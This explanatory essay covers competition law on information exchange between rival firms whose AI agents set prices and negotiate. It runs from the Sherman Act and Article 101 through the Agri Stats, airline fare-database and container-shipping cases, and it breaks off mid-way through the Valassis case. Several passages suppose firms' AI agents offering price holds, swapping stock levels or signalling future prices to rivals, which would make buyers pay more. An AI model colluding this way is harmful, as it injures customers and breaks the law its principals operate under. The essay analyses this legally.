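# Antitrust law on information exchange when firms' AI agents communicate

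## What competition law forbids and what business agents say to each other

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rival firms from coordinating how they compete. Its best-known target is the price-fixing cartel, but it also covers information exchange, in which competitors share competitively sensitive information directly or through a third party. Courts and legislators made these rules for people who meet, phone and write letters. Firms now use AI systems to set prices, negotiate with suppliers and respond to other firms' systems, so two companies may exchange messages that no employee reads.

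This example of a small market shows what the rules protect. Firms A and B sell the same industrial fasteners. Each unit costs them $60, and competition keeps the price at $70. The $10 difference covers overheads and an ordinary return. Each firm has a sales agent, an AI system that quotes prices and takes orders. Firm C buys from both through its own purchasing agent. Vendor V, a software company, supplies both A and B.

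Suppose C needs 1,000 units a month and splits the order evenly. If A alone asks $80, C buys from B instead. If both ask $80, C pays $10,000 a month more, and A and B each earn an extra $5,000. But B could then quote $78, win the whole order and earn an extra $8,000 instead, and A knows this. The high price lasts only if each firm has some assurance about what the other will charge. A promise gives that assurance. Information also gives it, to a lesser degree, because A no longer has to guess if it can see B's next quote or how much stock B needs to sell. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *AI and collusion* (2026), calls information competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty about competition in a market and could influence other businesses' strategy. Unpublished future prices are the clearest example.

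### The three prohibitions

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the US Congress passed in 1890, outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between US states or with other countries. A breach is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "all agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have as their "object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". An undertaking is, roughly, a business. The article's first example is direct or indirect price fixing. Its third paragraph exempts arrangements that improve production or distribution or promote technical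 progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and real competition remains.

The UK's Chapter I prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, follows the European wording. It covers agreements, decisions and concerted practices whose object or effect is the "prevention, restriction or distortion of competition within the United Kingdom". Since January 2025 it has also covered conduct abroad that is likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on British trade. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover.

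The American statute requires an agreement, meaning a shared commitment between separate firms, which a court may infer from conduct. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, cites a common formula, "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". If the sales directors of A and B decide together over dinner that neither will quote below $80, they have made an agreement. They do not have to sign anything. A "gentleman's agreement" counts in Europe too, as Oxford University Press's *EU competition law* notes.

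EU and UK law also prohibit concerted practices, in which firms don't reach an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. For example, firm B's director might tell firm A's director that B will charge $80 in March. A's director promises nothing, but in March both firms list a price of $80. US law has no separate category for this conduct, so a claimant must persuade the court that the same facts amount to an agreement.

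How much the other side must then prove depends on the kind of agreement. Under the US per se rule, some agreements, especially price fixing, are illegal without proof of their effects, so the dinner pact breaks the law even if B cheats on it the next morning. The law professors Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) write in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* that a cartel likewise stays illegal even if the computers fail to carry it out. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which has a court weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If A and B shared a warehouse, a court would weigh the savings on storage against any loss of competition.

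The nearest European and British counterpart to the per se rule is the restriction by object, which is conduct harmful enough by nature that the authority need not prove its effects. For example, A and B restrict competition by object if they agree that A will serve customers in the north and B those in the south. The two rules differ because any agreement can, at least in theory, qualify for the exception in Article 101(3). An information exchange can fall under the strict rules or the lenient ones, depending on what the data reveal and how the firms share them.

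None of this covers tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement because they anticipate each other's reactions. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may both stay expensive because each owner knows the other will match a cut within the hour. Drivers are no better off than under a cartel. Sethi attributes the law's tolerance of this to problems of proof and remedy. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, since a rise in the cost of fuel would raise both stations' prices just as a plan would. And a judge could stop the owners from reacting to each other only by setting their prices or making them hide their price signs, which would do more harm than good. The UK has a partial workaround, because the CMA may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether the businesses had reached any understanding.

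### How far firms use agents

A business agent is an AI system that a firm authorises to price, buy, sell, negotiate or share data on its behalf. Older pricing software applies a rule or a statistical model to a feed of numbers, whereas an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, plans several steps, operates other systems and can write to the person or agent it is dealing with. *AI agents* (2026), by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes agents that reason, plan and coordinate with other agents with some autonomy.

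Few firms yet let AI agents set prices. McKinsey's *B2B pricing* (2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of 419 people who make pricing decisions at companies that sell to other businesses. For most pricing tasks, including list prices and quotes, the share using agents was close to zero, while about a fifth used generative AI. Between 5 and 10 percent had fully scaled agents in any use, and another 40 to 60 percent said they were scaling them. The second figure is hard to reconcile with near-zero use on most tasks, unless "scaling" includes many pilots. Between 65 and 85 percent expected to adopt generative AI or agents in pricing within one to three years. McKinsey sells pricing services, so its forecast deserves more caution than its low count of current users.

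When agents do handle prices, people often approve the changes. McKinsey describes a distributor with $15 billion in sales whose agent generated recommendations across hundreds of thousands of weekly price changes. Staff spent the following month reviewing and approving them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues note that software vendors also offer ready-made designs for merchant agents. These agents connect to a seller's catalogue, inventory and prices, and can queue price changes for an operator to approve.

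Negotiation seems further along. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals at scale. Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, gave more detail on a podcast in October 2026, which Bao Yilong summarised in *a16z对话*. Keil said large companies used to pay bills of less than $50,000 without haggling because they lacked the staff, and that Lio's agent now negotiates them. By his account, a person approves every round at first. As customers come to trust the system, they raise the limit under which it may act alone from thousands of dollars to tens and then hundreds of thousands. A human engineer stays involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil has a commercial interest in these claims, and broader figures on agents in purchasing are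 scarce. *Procurement faces rising pressure* (Digital Commerce 360, 2025) reported that 85 percent of procurement leaders were piloting or using AI, but that figure covers all kinds of AI.

The deals Keil describes are between buyers and sellers, not between competitors. Regulators mostly treat collusion by agents as a future risk. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that the current reality of such systems "may be modest". Stakeholders told the Autorité that collusion could arise in online shopping if agents began taking part in price negotiations, which Keil says they already do in corporate purchasing.

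Courts have rarely had to deal with any of this. The law firm Goodwin Procter wrote in *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination For The Digital Age* (December 2025) that no case had yet tested business practices involving decisions by AI agents. In July 2026, Sethi still described the scholarly arguments about self-taught pricing systems as "only anticipatory". A lawyer advising A or B today therefore has to reason from cases about people, databases and conventional software.

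### Four scenarios from 2017

Before language models could bargain, Ezrachi and Stucke classified the ways computers might help firms collude, and the CMA still uses their classification. The table lists each scenario with their view of the evidence and the liability.

| Scenario | What happens | Evidence of agreement | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People form a cartel and use computers to carry it out, monitor it and punish cheats. | Strong | Illegal per se |
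| Hub and spoke | Competitors use a single algorithm to determine their prices, so that separate contracts with its supplier can align a whole market. | Mixed | Per se rule or rule of reason |
| Predictable agent | Each firm, on its own, designs software that reacts to market changes in a foreseeable way, aware that its rivals are likely to do the same. | None | Possibly under other provisions |
| Digital eye | Each firm gives self-learning software a goal such as maximum profit, and the software works out the means, which may include high prices. | None | Unclear |

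The "other provisions" do not require an agreement. They are Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, and Article 102 of the EU treaty, which bans abuse of a dominant position.

Only the messenger scenario, in which people agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement, has produced easy cases. In 2015 the US Department of Justice brought charges over an agreement between David Topkins and other poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace to use particular pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes. A year later the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on the same marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In both cases the offence was the agreement between people, which the software helped them carry out faster.

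Sethi argues that the other three scenarios should count as agreements too, because the old reasons for tolerating tacit collusion do not apply to software. Experts can check a program's code for rules that respond to a rival's price. They can run a self-taught system in a simulated market to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. For a shared algorithm, they can check whether subscribers' average prices rise as more firms sign up. A court could then ban the offending feature without setting anyone's prices. This approach would address the difficulties of proof and remedy fairly well, if the tests are as reliable as Sethi expects. But it is still a proposal, and Sethi acknowledges that many courts and scholars have treated all three scenarios as beyond the reach of antitrust law.

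The law's requirement of an agreement is hard to apply to AI agents that use language. Suppose firm A's sales agent writes to firm B's that A will hold its price at $80 if B does, and B's agent accepts. The agents have exchanged an offer and an acceptance, much as two cartel members would, but no person at either firm has agreed to anything. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp observes in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it. A court could therefore treat the exchange as an agreement between A and B, if each firm is responsible for what its agent writes.

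### Five channels between A and B

Most contact between the two firms would look more ordinary than an open offer of that kind. For example, A's agent might send B's agent a direct message asking for 200 units because A is short of stock and has an order to fill. B would learn something about A's inventory from the request. The legal questions are when such a message becomes an unlawful exchange of information and whether it matters that no employee saw it.

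An agent can reveal its firm's plans to rivals through published prices, without sending them a message. A's agent might post a list price of $80 that takes effect in thirty days. C can use the notice to plan its purchases, and B can use it to decide whether to follow. The posting could be news for customers, or it could be signalling, which means telling rivals about one's intentions through public or semi-public acts. *Agentic AI*, from the legal site Lexgo, treats the boundary between lawful parallel conduct and illegal signalling as hard to draw.

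The operator of a shared platform can contact both firms at once. If A and B list their fasteners on the same online marketplace, its operator could send every seller's agent a notice proposing that no one charge less than $80. Both agents receive it and neither replies. Have A and B accepted the proposal, and would it matter if their agents had stored the notice without processing it?

Buyers have always told one supplier what another has quoted, as C's purchasing agent does when it tells A's agent that B is asking $71. This normally pushes prices down. But the same agent could tell A that B will raise its price to $80 next month if A does too, and a steel supplier that sells to both A and B could carry the same message. The CMA notes that indirect exchange through third parties can be illegal under UK law. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a third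 party (the hub), such as a common customer or supplier. At what point does that customer or supplier become a hub, and what would prove the rim, the agreement among the spokes themselves?

Vendor V's software might recommend a price to A using A's own records and public data, or it might use confidential figures from both A and B. If A and B never communicate but both follow a recommendation of $80, have they agreed to anything, and does the answer depend on whose data the software used? The two firms may also share a model supplier without realising it. According to the Autorité's *Opinion 26-A-05* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, so the agents of A and B could run on the same company's model even if the firms bought their software from different suppliers. Is a shared model enough to connect A and B in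 law if neither firm's data reaches the other through it?

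## Rivals that swap data: from lumber reports to Agri Stats

For more than a century, American courts have ruled on data sharing between competitors without settling on a simple rule. The Supreme Court condemned one trade association's reports in 1921 and approved another's in 1925. The cases differed mainly in what the members shared, how much detail they gave and who else could see it. A court would ask the same things about the messages between A's and B's agents.

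### From lumber to oil workers' pay

In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), about 365 hardwood producers, which together made roughly a third of the country's hardwood, had joined their trade association's Open Competition Plan. Each member reported its sales daily and its production and stock monthly, and agreed to open its books to audit. The association sent back a weekly list of sales with the prices and the buyers' names, and at regular meetings its manager warned members not to produce too much. The Court held that the Plan was a scheme to restrict output and raise prices. The majority reasoned that real competitors do not give their rivals the smallest details of their business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that isolated mills that knew little about the market could compete more sensibly if they knew more.

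The Court approved a partly similar exchange in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). Every week, flooring makers reported the date, quantity, grade and price of their sales, and their association circulated the compiled statistics. But the figures covered completed sales and differed little from publicly available information, and the government failed to show that the members had used them to agree on prices or output.

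In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern states exchanged prices without an association or reports. When a firm needed to know what price a rival had last charged or quoted to a particular customer, it asked, and a rival that answered expected the same favour in return. Together the firms made about 90 percent of the region's shipments, and their boxes were much alike. The Court found that the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range and held it unlawful, although prices had been drifting down and new firms had been entering the market.

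*Container* left some doubt about whether sharing prices was illegal in itself. The Court resolved it in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case in which plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check the discounts they were offering. The Court said that sharing prices is not a per se violation and can even make a market more competitive. It said judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential to harm competition.

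*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied these ideas to pay. Roberta Todd, an oil company employee, sued fourteen oil companies that had shared salary data through a consultant. The data included current pay and budgets for future rises, and some averages covered as few as three companies. Employees could not see any of it. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but a federal appeals court reinstated it.

A lawyer applying these rulings would check the market, the data exchanged and who can see them. An exchange does more harm where a few firms sell much the same product, because each can easily work out what a rival's figures mean for its own prices. Recent data reveal more than old data, and plans reveal more than either. A list of sales to named customers shows what each firm did, which an average may hide. Whether the figures are public also matters, because buyers can use public figures to bargain.

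### The exchange as the offence and as the evidence

A plaintiff can challenge the exchange itself by claiming that A and B agreed to share figures and that the sharing harmed competition, even if they never agreed on a price. Courts judge this claim under the rule of reason, which has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition, either directly, for example through higher prices, or indirectly, through the firms' market power and some evidence that the exchange is harmful. The defendants can then show that the exchange has a benefit. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way.

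The plaintiff can instead claim that A and B fixed prices, with the exchange as part of the proof. The per se rule then applies, so nobody has to measure the harm, but the plaintiff must persuade the court that the firms agreed on prices or output. The exchange helps as a plus factor, a fact beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent action. For example, a court may doubt that A would tell B its prices every Friday unless the two had an understanding.

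### How data hold a cartel together

The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains its settlement with the data company Agri Stats, lists three ways shared data can weaken competition. Even without colluding, firms may stop cutting prices because they know rivals will see and match each cut. Firms that do collude can use the data to catch and punish cheaters. And because the data make a cartel easier to run, they also make starting one more tempting.

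A simple example shows how much it matters to catch a cheat quickly. Suppose two firms each earn 50 a day while they keep to a high price. One can secretly undercut the other, take the whole market and earn 100 a day until the other finds out, T days later. A price war then follows, and neither firm earns anything again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next day's profit. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 tomorrow is worth 90 today. The weight is lower for a firm that is impatient or fears the market will disappear.

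A firm that colludes forever earns 50 + 50δ + 50δ² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats earns 100 a day for T days, worth 100(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). Collusion pays at least as well as cheating if 50 ≥ 100(1 − δ^T), which simplifies to δ^T ≥ 1/2.

| T | When the cheated firm finds out | Lowest δ at which collusion holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After one day | 0.50 |
| 2 | After two days | 0.71 |
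| 30 | After a month | 0.98 |

If δ is 0.9, the cartel survives a delay of six days but not seven. Messages between agents can reduce the delay to almost nothing. If sales are spread evenly through the day and B's agent learns of A's price cut within an hour, T is 1/24 and the lowest δ that supports collusion is close to zero, so even a very impatient firm would gain more by keeping to the high price.

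The model exaggerates the effect in some markets. If C bought a whole year's fasteners in one order, A could undercut B once and keep the gain for a year, however quickly the agents communicated. Interest alone also makes little difference over a month. A firm that discounted future profits only for interest would have a daily δ above 0.999, and would not undercut its rival even if reports came monthly. Delay matters most when a firm has another reason to want the money now, such as a big customer that may leave.

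A firm that cheats on a cartel can also lie about its prices. If A's agent writes that A is still charging $80, the message is useful to B only if B can believe it. The Department therefore counts reliability among the features that make an exchange dangerous. An agent that forwards figures straight from A's order system would be more useful to a cartel than one that composes its own reports.

### Agri Stats and the meat processors

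Agri Stats, an Indiana company, made its data reliable by taking figures on prices, output, costs and profits directly from the accounting systems of America's largest chicken, pork and turkey processors and auditing those figures. It sold the processors reports that compared their results. According to the Justice Department, weekly reports contained data 6 to 13 days old, and monthly reports data 30 to 60 days old.

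A sales report showed how a processor's price for a product, such as one type of packaged chicken breast, compared with the national average and with the highest 25% of prices. It also showed the processor's rank among sellers and how much more money it could make by charging more. Some categories covered only two companies. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocers and restaurants, so the processors knew more than their customers did. A processor near the bottom of the price ranking could raise its price with some confidence, because its customers would find few cheaper sellers.

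The Department's economist, Marc Rysman, tested whether processors used the reports in this way. In a competitive market, unusually low prices should rise about as often as unusually high prices fall. Rysman found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price when Agri Stats marked it low as they were to cut a price when Agri Stats marked it high.

Agri Stats had also stopped its pork and turkey reports in response to private lawsuits, which allowed a comparison of prices before and after. The plaintiffs' own expert found that, after controlling for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent once processors stopped taking part. The expert also found that bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6 percent when it stopped. These findings have not been tested at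 trial. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price rises or cuts in output.

The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the case. In February 2026, Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota refused to decide it without a trial because "numerous issues of material fact" remained (Vasant, 2026, *Agri Stats must face May 4 trial in DOJ antitrust suit*). The case would have led to the first federal enforcement trial about information exchange in decades, but the parties settled in May.

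The proposed consent decree, a court order that ends the case on agreed conditions, bars Agri Stats from sharing sales reports or non-public prices among processors. The company may still report on production, costs and labour, but with few exceptions only as industry averages. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if they reflect production decisions. A figure that covers half or more of a segment's sales must include data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70 percent. Agri Stats must also offer most of its reports to buyers on reasonable terms and pay for a monitor, who will normally serve for seven years.

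The Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) opened a 60-day comment period on 5 June. The court can now enter the decree if it finds that doing so is in the public interest, but there were no reports by early December that it had. An interim order of 18 May already requires Agri Stats to follow the decree's terms. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), the lawyer Lee Hepner called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" and complained that it left the company in business.

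### Three meats, three rulings

Meat buyers brought their own suits over the same company's reports. The courts disagreed about whether the exchange itself could be illegal, largely because the evidence differed. In the chicken case, a judge rejected that claim in 2023 because the data were too old and the reports producers received did not contain their rivals' prices and production figures. In the pork case, Judge Tunheim let the claim proceed in 2025. There was evidence that processors had tried to match the anonymous figures to companies, with an estimated success rate of 60 percent.

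In July 2026, Judge Sunil Harjani of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the claim against the exchange in the turkey case before trial (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs' experts had shown how a processor could calculate a rival's price from an average of two companies. But the plaintiffs could not show that any processor had done so, or that processors had used the reports to watch each other's output. Because Agri Stats had averaged the raw figures before sending them out, the judge thought the exchange was closer to *Maple Flooring* than to *Container*.

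This ruling protects data services less than it might appear to. The claim took up five pages of the plaintiffs' sixty-page brief, and the judge noted that sharing averages could still harm competition in another case, even one about Agri Stats. It is unclear how the claim would have fared if Rysman's analysis had supported it.

The price-fixing claim did better, and the judge sent it to trial against Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage. Processors had discussed production cuts with each other, and their internal documents contained phrases such as "do our part" and "industry discipline", according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment And Sends Turkey Price-Fixing Claims* (2026). The judge dismissed the claim against Foster and Perdue because merely knowing about rivals' cuts and profiting from them did not make a company part of a conspiracy.

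The direct purchasers' case ended without a jury hearing it when the court approved settlements of about $90 million with six turkey producers and Agri Stats on 24 November. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) notes that the settlements did not establish that anyone had broken the law. Other buyers may still get a trial, since a later order allows some of them to pursue claims against Tyson and another company, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*.

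### Why firms compare themselves with rivals

Benchmarking, which compares a firm's results with those of other firms, has legitimate uses. A chicken producer that learns its birds eat more feed per pound than average can look for the waste. According to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), Agri Stats' president, Eric Scholer, said that its reports had helped chicken producers expand and cut costs. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* argues more broadly that industry surveys of costs, pay and sales help firms compete.

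The Justice Department accepts that inefficient firms can learn from efficient ones, but argues that firms have less reason to innovate if their rivals can quickly copy the result. A stronger objection came from Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, who said when the settlement was announced that it was "a significant red flag" for companies to share information with close competitors but think it too sensitive for the wider market.

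Benchmarking is much easier to defend for costs than for prices. A producer can discover that it wastes feed without learning what its rivals charge for chicken breast. The proposed decree roughly follows this distinction. It would end the price reports and keep the cost averages.

### Guidance withdrawn and not yet replaced

Such surveys once had a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the federal agencies would normally not sue. It came from 1990s policy statements on health care, which other industries also relied on. A third party had to run the survey. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed.

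The old safe harbour was stricter than the proposed Agri Stats decree on all three numerical limits. The decree accepts data half as old, from as few as three processors. But it relies more on excluding prices and letting customers see the results, neither of which the safe harbour required.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented and has since said that the withdrawal left "millions of businesses in the dark", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should say about topics including data sharing and pricing algorithms. The American Action Forum wants new safe harbours based on the age of the data, the number of firms and the largest firm's share.

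The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia disagree. They told the agencies that no exchange should escape scrutiny just because the data are old or averaged, pass through a third party or come from many sellers. They want courts to weigh all these facts together, along with the exchange's actual effects. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, reported in mid-August that the agencies had not yet decided what to adopt. Fixed thresholds would be easier to build into software, but firms could design an exchange to fall just within them.

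In the meantime, the Justice Department has explained its position in statements of interest, which advise courts in cases the government did not bring. It filed one in February 2026 in a case about makers of frozen potato products that shared data through a service called PotatoTrack. Schaeffer, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Intelligence*, identify the statement's two main arguments. The first is that firms act in concert if each shares information expecting to get some back. The second is that courts should examine the effects of each exchange rather than presume it lawful. The first argument has solid support in *Container*, where the box makers had only that expectation.

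In March the Department argued in a statement filed in the turkey case that plaintiffs need neither figures for individual firms nor a statistical comparison of prices before and after the exchange, if other evidence shows a tendency to harm competition. The Department took no side on the facts in either case, and courts do not have to follow its advice. The turkey plaintiffs lost their exchange claim less than four months later, but the reason was a lack of evidence about how processors had used the reports.

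### Three swaps between A's and B's agents

A's and B's agents could exchange data without the delay or averaging that helped the turkey processors. The Department warned in the pork case that firms now share information "more quickly, more frequently, and with increasing granularity", as quoted in JD Supra's *Department of Justice Signals Increased Scrutiny for Information Sharing*. Suppose the two agents send each other figures every morning, and a court holds the firms responsible for what their agents do. If each agent sends its figures in order to receive the other's, the Department would call that concerted action. The market also counts against them, because A and B sell the same product and C has nobody else to buy from.

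Last year's average prices are the least risky data the two firms could share, because A could learn little from them about B's next quote. A court would probably find no substantial harm unless the firms sell on annual contracts, in which case last year's price may still be the current one. The averaging itself gives no protection, since with only two firms each can subtract its own figures. If A and B sold equal amounts at a joint average of $70, and A's own average was $71, then B's was $69.

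Sharing current stock levels is more dangerous, even though they are not prices. If A learns that B has only 200 units left, it knows that C cannot place a large order with B, so it can quote C $80 instead of $70. If B's warehouse is full, A can expect B to offer discounts. The figures are current, they describe a single firm, and C never sees them. A single message asking to buy 200 units is easier to defend, because A needs the goods and has to say how many, but that need does not justify exchanging stock levels every day.

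C would still have to prove harm under the rule of reason, which the turkey buyers could not do. Agents may leave better evidence than turkey processors did. If A keeps its agent's logs, they might show that the agent read B's stock figure at 9:00 and raised its quote to C at 9:01.

Exchanging next week's prices is the worst case by every measure, and EU law generally treats it as a restriction by object. In the United States the exchange alone would still fall under the rule of reason, but C would have a good chance of proving an agreement to fix prices, which is illegal per se. Suppose A's agent writes on Friday that A will quote $80 from Monday, B's agent replies that B will do the same, and on Monday both quote $80. A seller acting alone has good reason to hide a planned increase from its only rival, which could undercut it. A's warning makes more sense if A expected B to follow, so a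 court could infer an agreement from these facts.

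## Airlines that signalled through a fare database

Rivals can also learn each other's plans from published prices. Customers need them to compare sellers, so the law has to separate announcements meant for buyers from those meant for competitors. The most detailed American attempt to do this began in December 1992, when the Justice Department sued eight large airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which ran a fare database that the airlines jointly owned.

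ATP collected fares from nearly every domestic airline. The airlines sent their changes at least once each weekday, and ATP distributed them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems travel agents used. A fare could carry a first ticket date, when sales were due to start, and a last ticket date, when they were due to stop. The airlines often moved these dates, or withdrew a fare before anyone could buy it. They could also attach footnotes to a fare, each labelled with a short code such as "A" or "32".

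### Bargaining through ticket dates

The Department alleged that the airlines used these fields to negotiate prices between April 1988 and May 1990. An airline that wanted an increase would file higher fares on a group of routes, with a first ticket date two weeks away and the same footnote code on every fare. Until that date, passengers could buy only at the old fares. Rivals could accept by filing the same fares with the same date, or make a counter-offer by filing a different fare or adding routes. If one of them held out, the others postponed the date, so no airline had to charge more than its rivals while they negotiated.

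The airlines removed discounts in a similar way. Suppose airline X sells a $150 discount fare on a route that matters to airline Y. Y matches that fare and also files a $150 fare on one of X's most profitable routes. Y gives both fares a last ticket date of this Friday and a footnote code it uses nowhere else. X can infer that Y is offering to end both fares on Friday if X ends its discount then too. X accepts by putting Friday's date on its own discount, and fares on both routes rise on Saturday.

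Travel agents could not follow these exchanges. Their systems showed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes, while the airlines' computers sorted all the changes and picked out the linked fares. The Department therefore called the exchange "essentially private", even though travel agents also received much of the data.

### Why the government called this an agreement

The Department's first claim was price fixing, which is illegal per se. The claim did not require an express promise, because the airlines had made proposals, bargained over them and given each other assurances before any higher fare took effect. They had also accepted unwanted increases on some routes in return for increases they wanted on others, and had punished airlines that discounted.

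The Department also brought a claim about the database itself, under the rule of reason. The airlines had plainly agreed to own and run ATP together, and the Department argued that the way they ran it made coordination unnecessarily easy. Airlines would normally struggle to settle on a common price because they have different costs, prefer different fares and sell on thousands of routes. They would also struggle to punish a discounter, because a retaliatory fare cut looks much like an ordinary one and other airlines might respond with cuts of their own. A shared footnote code showed airlines which discount had provoked the retaliation.

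According to Sethi, the airlines replied that all firms respond to their competitors' prices and that advance notice helped passengers. The Department answered that the dates changed too often for passengers to rely on them. An airline could also stop selling seats at a fare without warning, even before the fare's last ticket date. No court decided who was right. United and USAir settled on the day the Department filed the suit, and the other six airlines and ATP settled in March 1994, all without admitting that they had broken the law.

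### What the decrees took away

The consent decrees left each airline free to set its own fares but restricted the database fields it could use to bargain with other airlines. The terms for the second group of airlines, in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), closely follow those for United and USAir.

| Device | What it could tell a rival | Rule |
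|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | "We will raise this fare if you do" | Banned |
| Last ticket date | "We will end this discount if you do" | Allowed mainly for promotions that the airline advertises to the public |
| Footnote code | "These fares on different routes are part of one offer" | No empty footnotes, and no two codes for the same information |
| Fare code | The name of the airline that the message is for | May describe only the type of fare and its conditions |
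| A higher fare listed beside an identical cheaper one | "This is the price we want" | Banned if its only purpose is to communicate plans |

The last rule stopped an airline from signalling a proposed fare by putting it on sale immediately, knowing that no sensible passenger would buy it while the same seat cost less. Under other rules, ATP could not show fare changes to airlines before sending those changes to the reservation systems, or update the airlines more often than at least one of those systems updated its own records.

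Airlines could still say in general terms that rising costs would push up fares, as long as they gave no dates or amounts for particular routes. They could sell tickets in summer for flights in winter. Each airline could also consider all public information about its rivals' fares when setting its own.

### Shipping lines that announced only increases

European regulators faced a simpler version of the same problem. Between 2009 and 2015, fourteen container shipping companies regularly announced price increases on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks before they took effect. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) describes a typical round of announcements on routes from the Far East to Europe. On 26 September 2012, two carriers announced increases of $525 and $505 per standard container from 1 November. By 25 October the other twelve had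 announced increases for the same day, all between $500 and $550.

There were 7 to 12 such rounds a year on these routes. The carriers never announced a decrease, although prices were often falling. Their notices gave the size of the increase but not the total price, so customers could not use them to compare carriers. Customers also could not rely on the announced increase, because carriers sometimes postponed or changed it after seeing what the others did.

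The Commission was concerned that this might be a concerted practice and a restriction by object. A genuinely public announcement by one firm is generally lawful in the EU, but the Commission thought this could change when competitors responded with their own. It did not find an infringement, and the carriers denied one but made commitments that bound them for three years from December 2016. They would stop announcing price increases without the resulting price. Any price a carrier chose to publish had to include the five main charges, which make up about 90 percent of the total, and could be published no more than 31 days before it took effect. The carrier could then charge less than the published price but not more.

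### Who can use the announcement, and who pays if it fails

The airline and shipping settlements both depend on whether customers can act on an announcement and whether the seller can withdraw it without losing money. Suppose seller A raises its price for fasteners from $70 to $80 today and its rival B stays at $70. A loses customer C's order for 500 units and the $5,000 a month it earned above its unit costs. If A instead announces $80 for next month and cancels the increase when B does not follow, it loses nothing. The announcement is therefore worth making even if B will probably ignore it, so C learns little from it.

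A binding offer to customers is harder to explain as a message to rivals. But the shipping commitments made announced prices binding only as maximums, so a carrier could still announce a high price and then discount if nobody followed. A shippers' association also told the European Commission that published prices were far higher than the prices customers actually paid, and a ceiling that high would commit a carrier to very little. The commitments gave stronger protection by making announcements useful to customers, who could compare nearly complete prices and knew the most they would have to pay. The American decrees were stricter because they required every fare in the database to be on sale already.

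### Invitations that nobody accepts

If one firm proposes a price increase and a competitor does nothing, they have made no agreement that could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The FTC can still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act against an invitation to collude, in which a firm tells a competitor that it is ready to coordinate on price or output.

Valassis, which published coupon booklets for Sunday newspapers, had one American rival, News America. In 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price by 5 percent to $6.30 a page per thousand booklets. News America did not match the increase and won some of Valassis's customers. The price war that followed pushed prices below $5 by 2004. That July, the chief executive of Valassis opened a conference call with financial analysts, which Valassis knew News America would be listening to, by offering a truce. Valassis would quote News America's customers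 no less than $6, but it would resume the war unless it soon saw "concrete evidence" that News America was doing the same.

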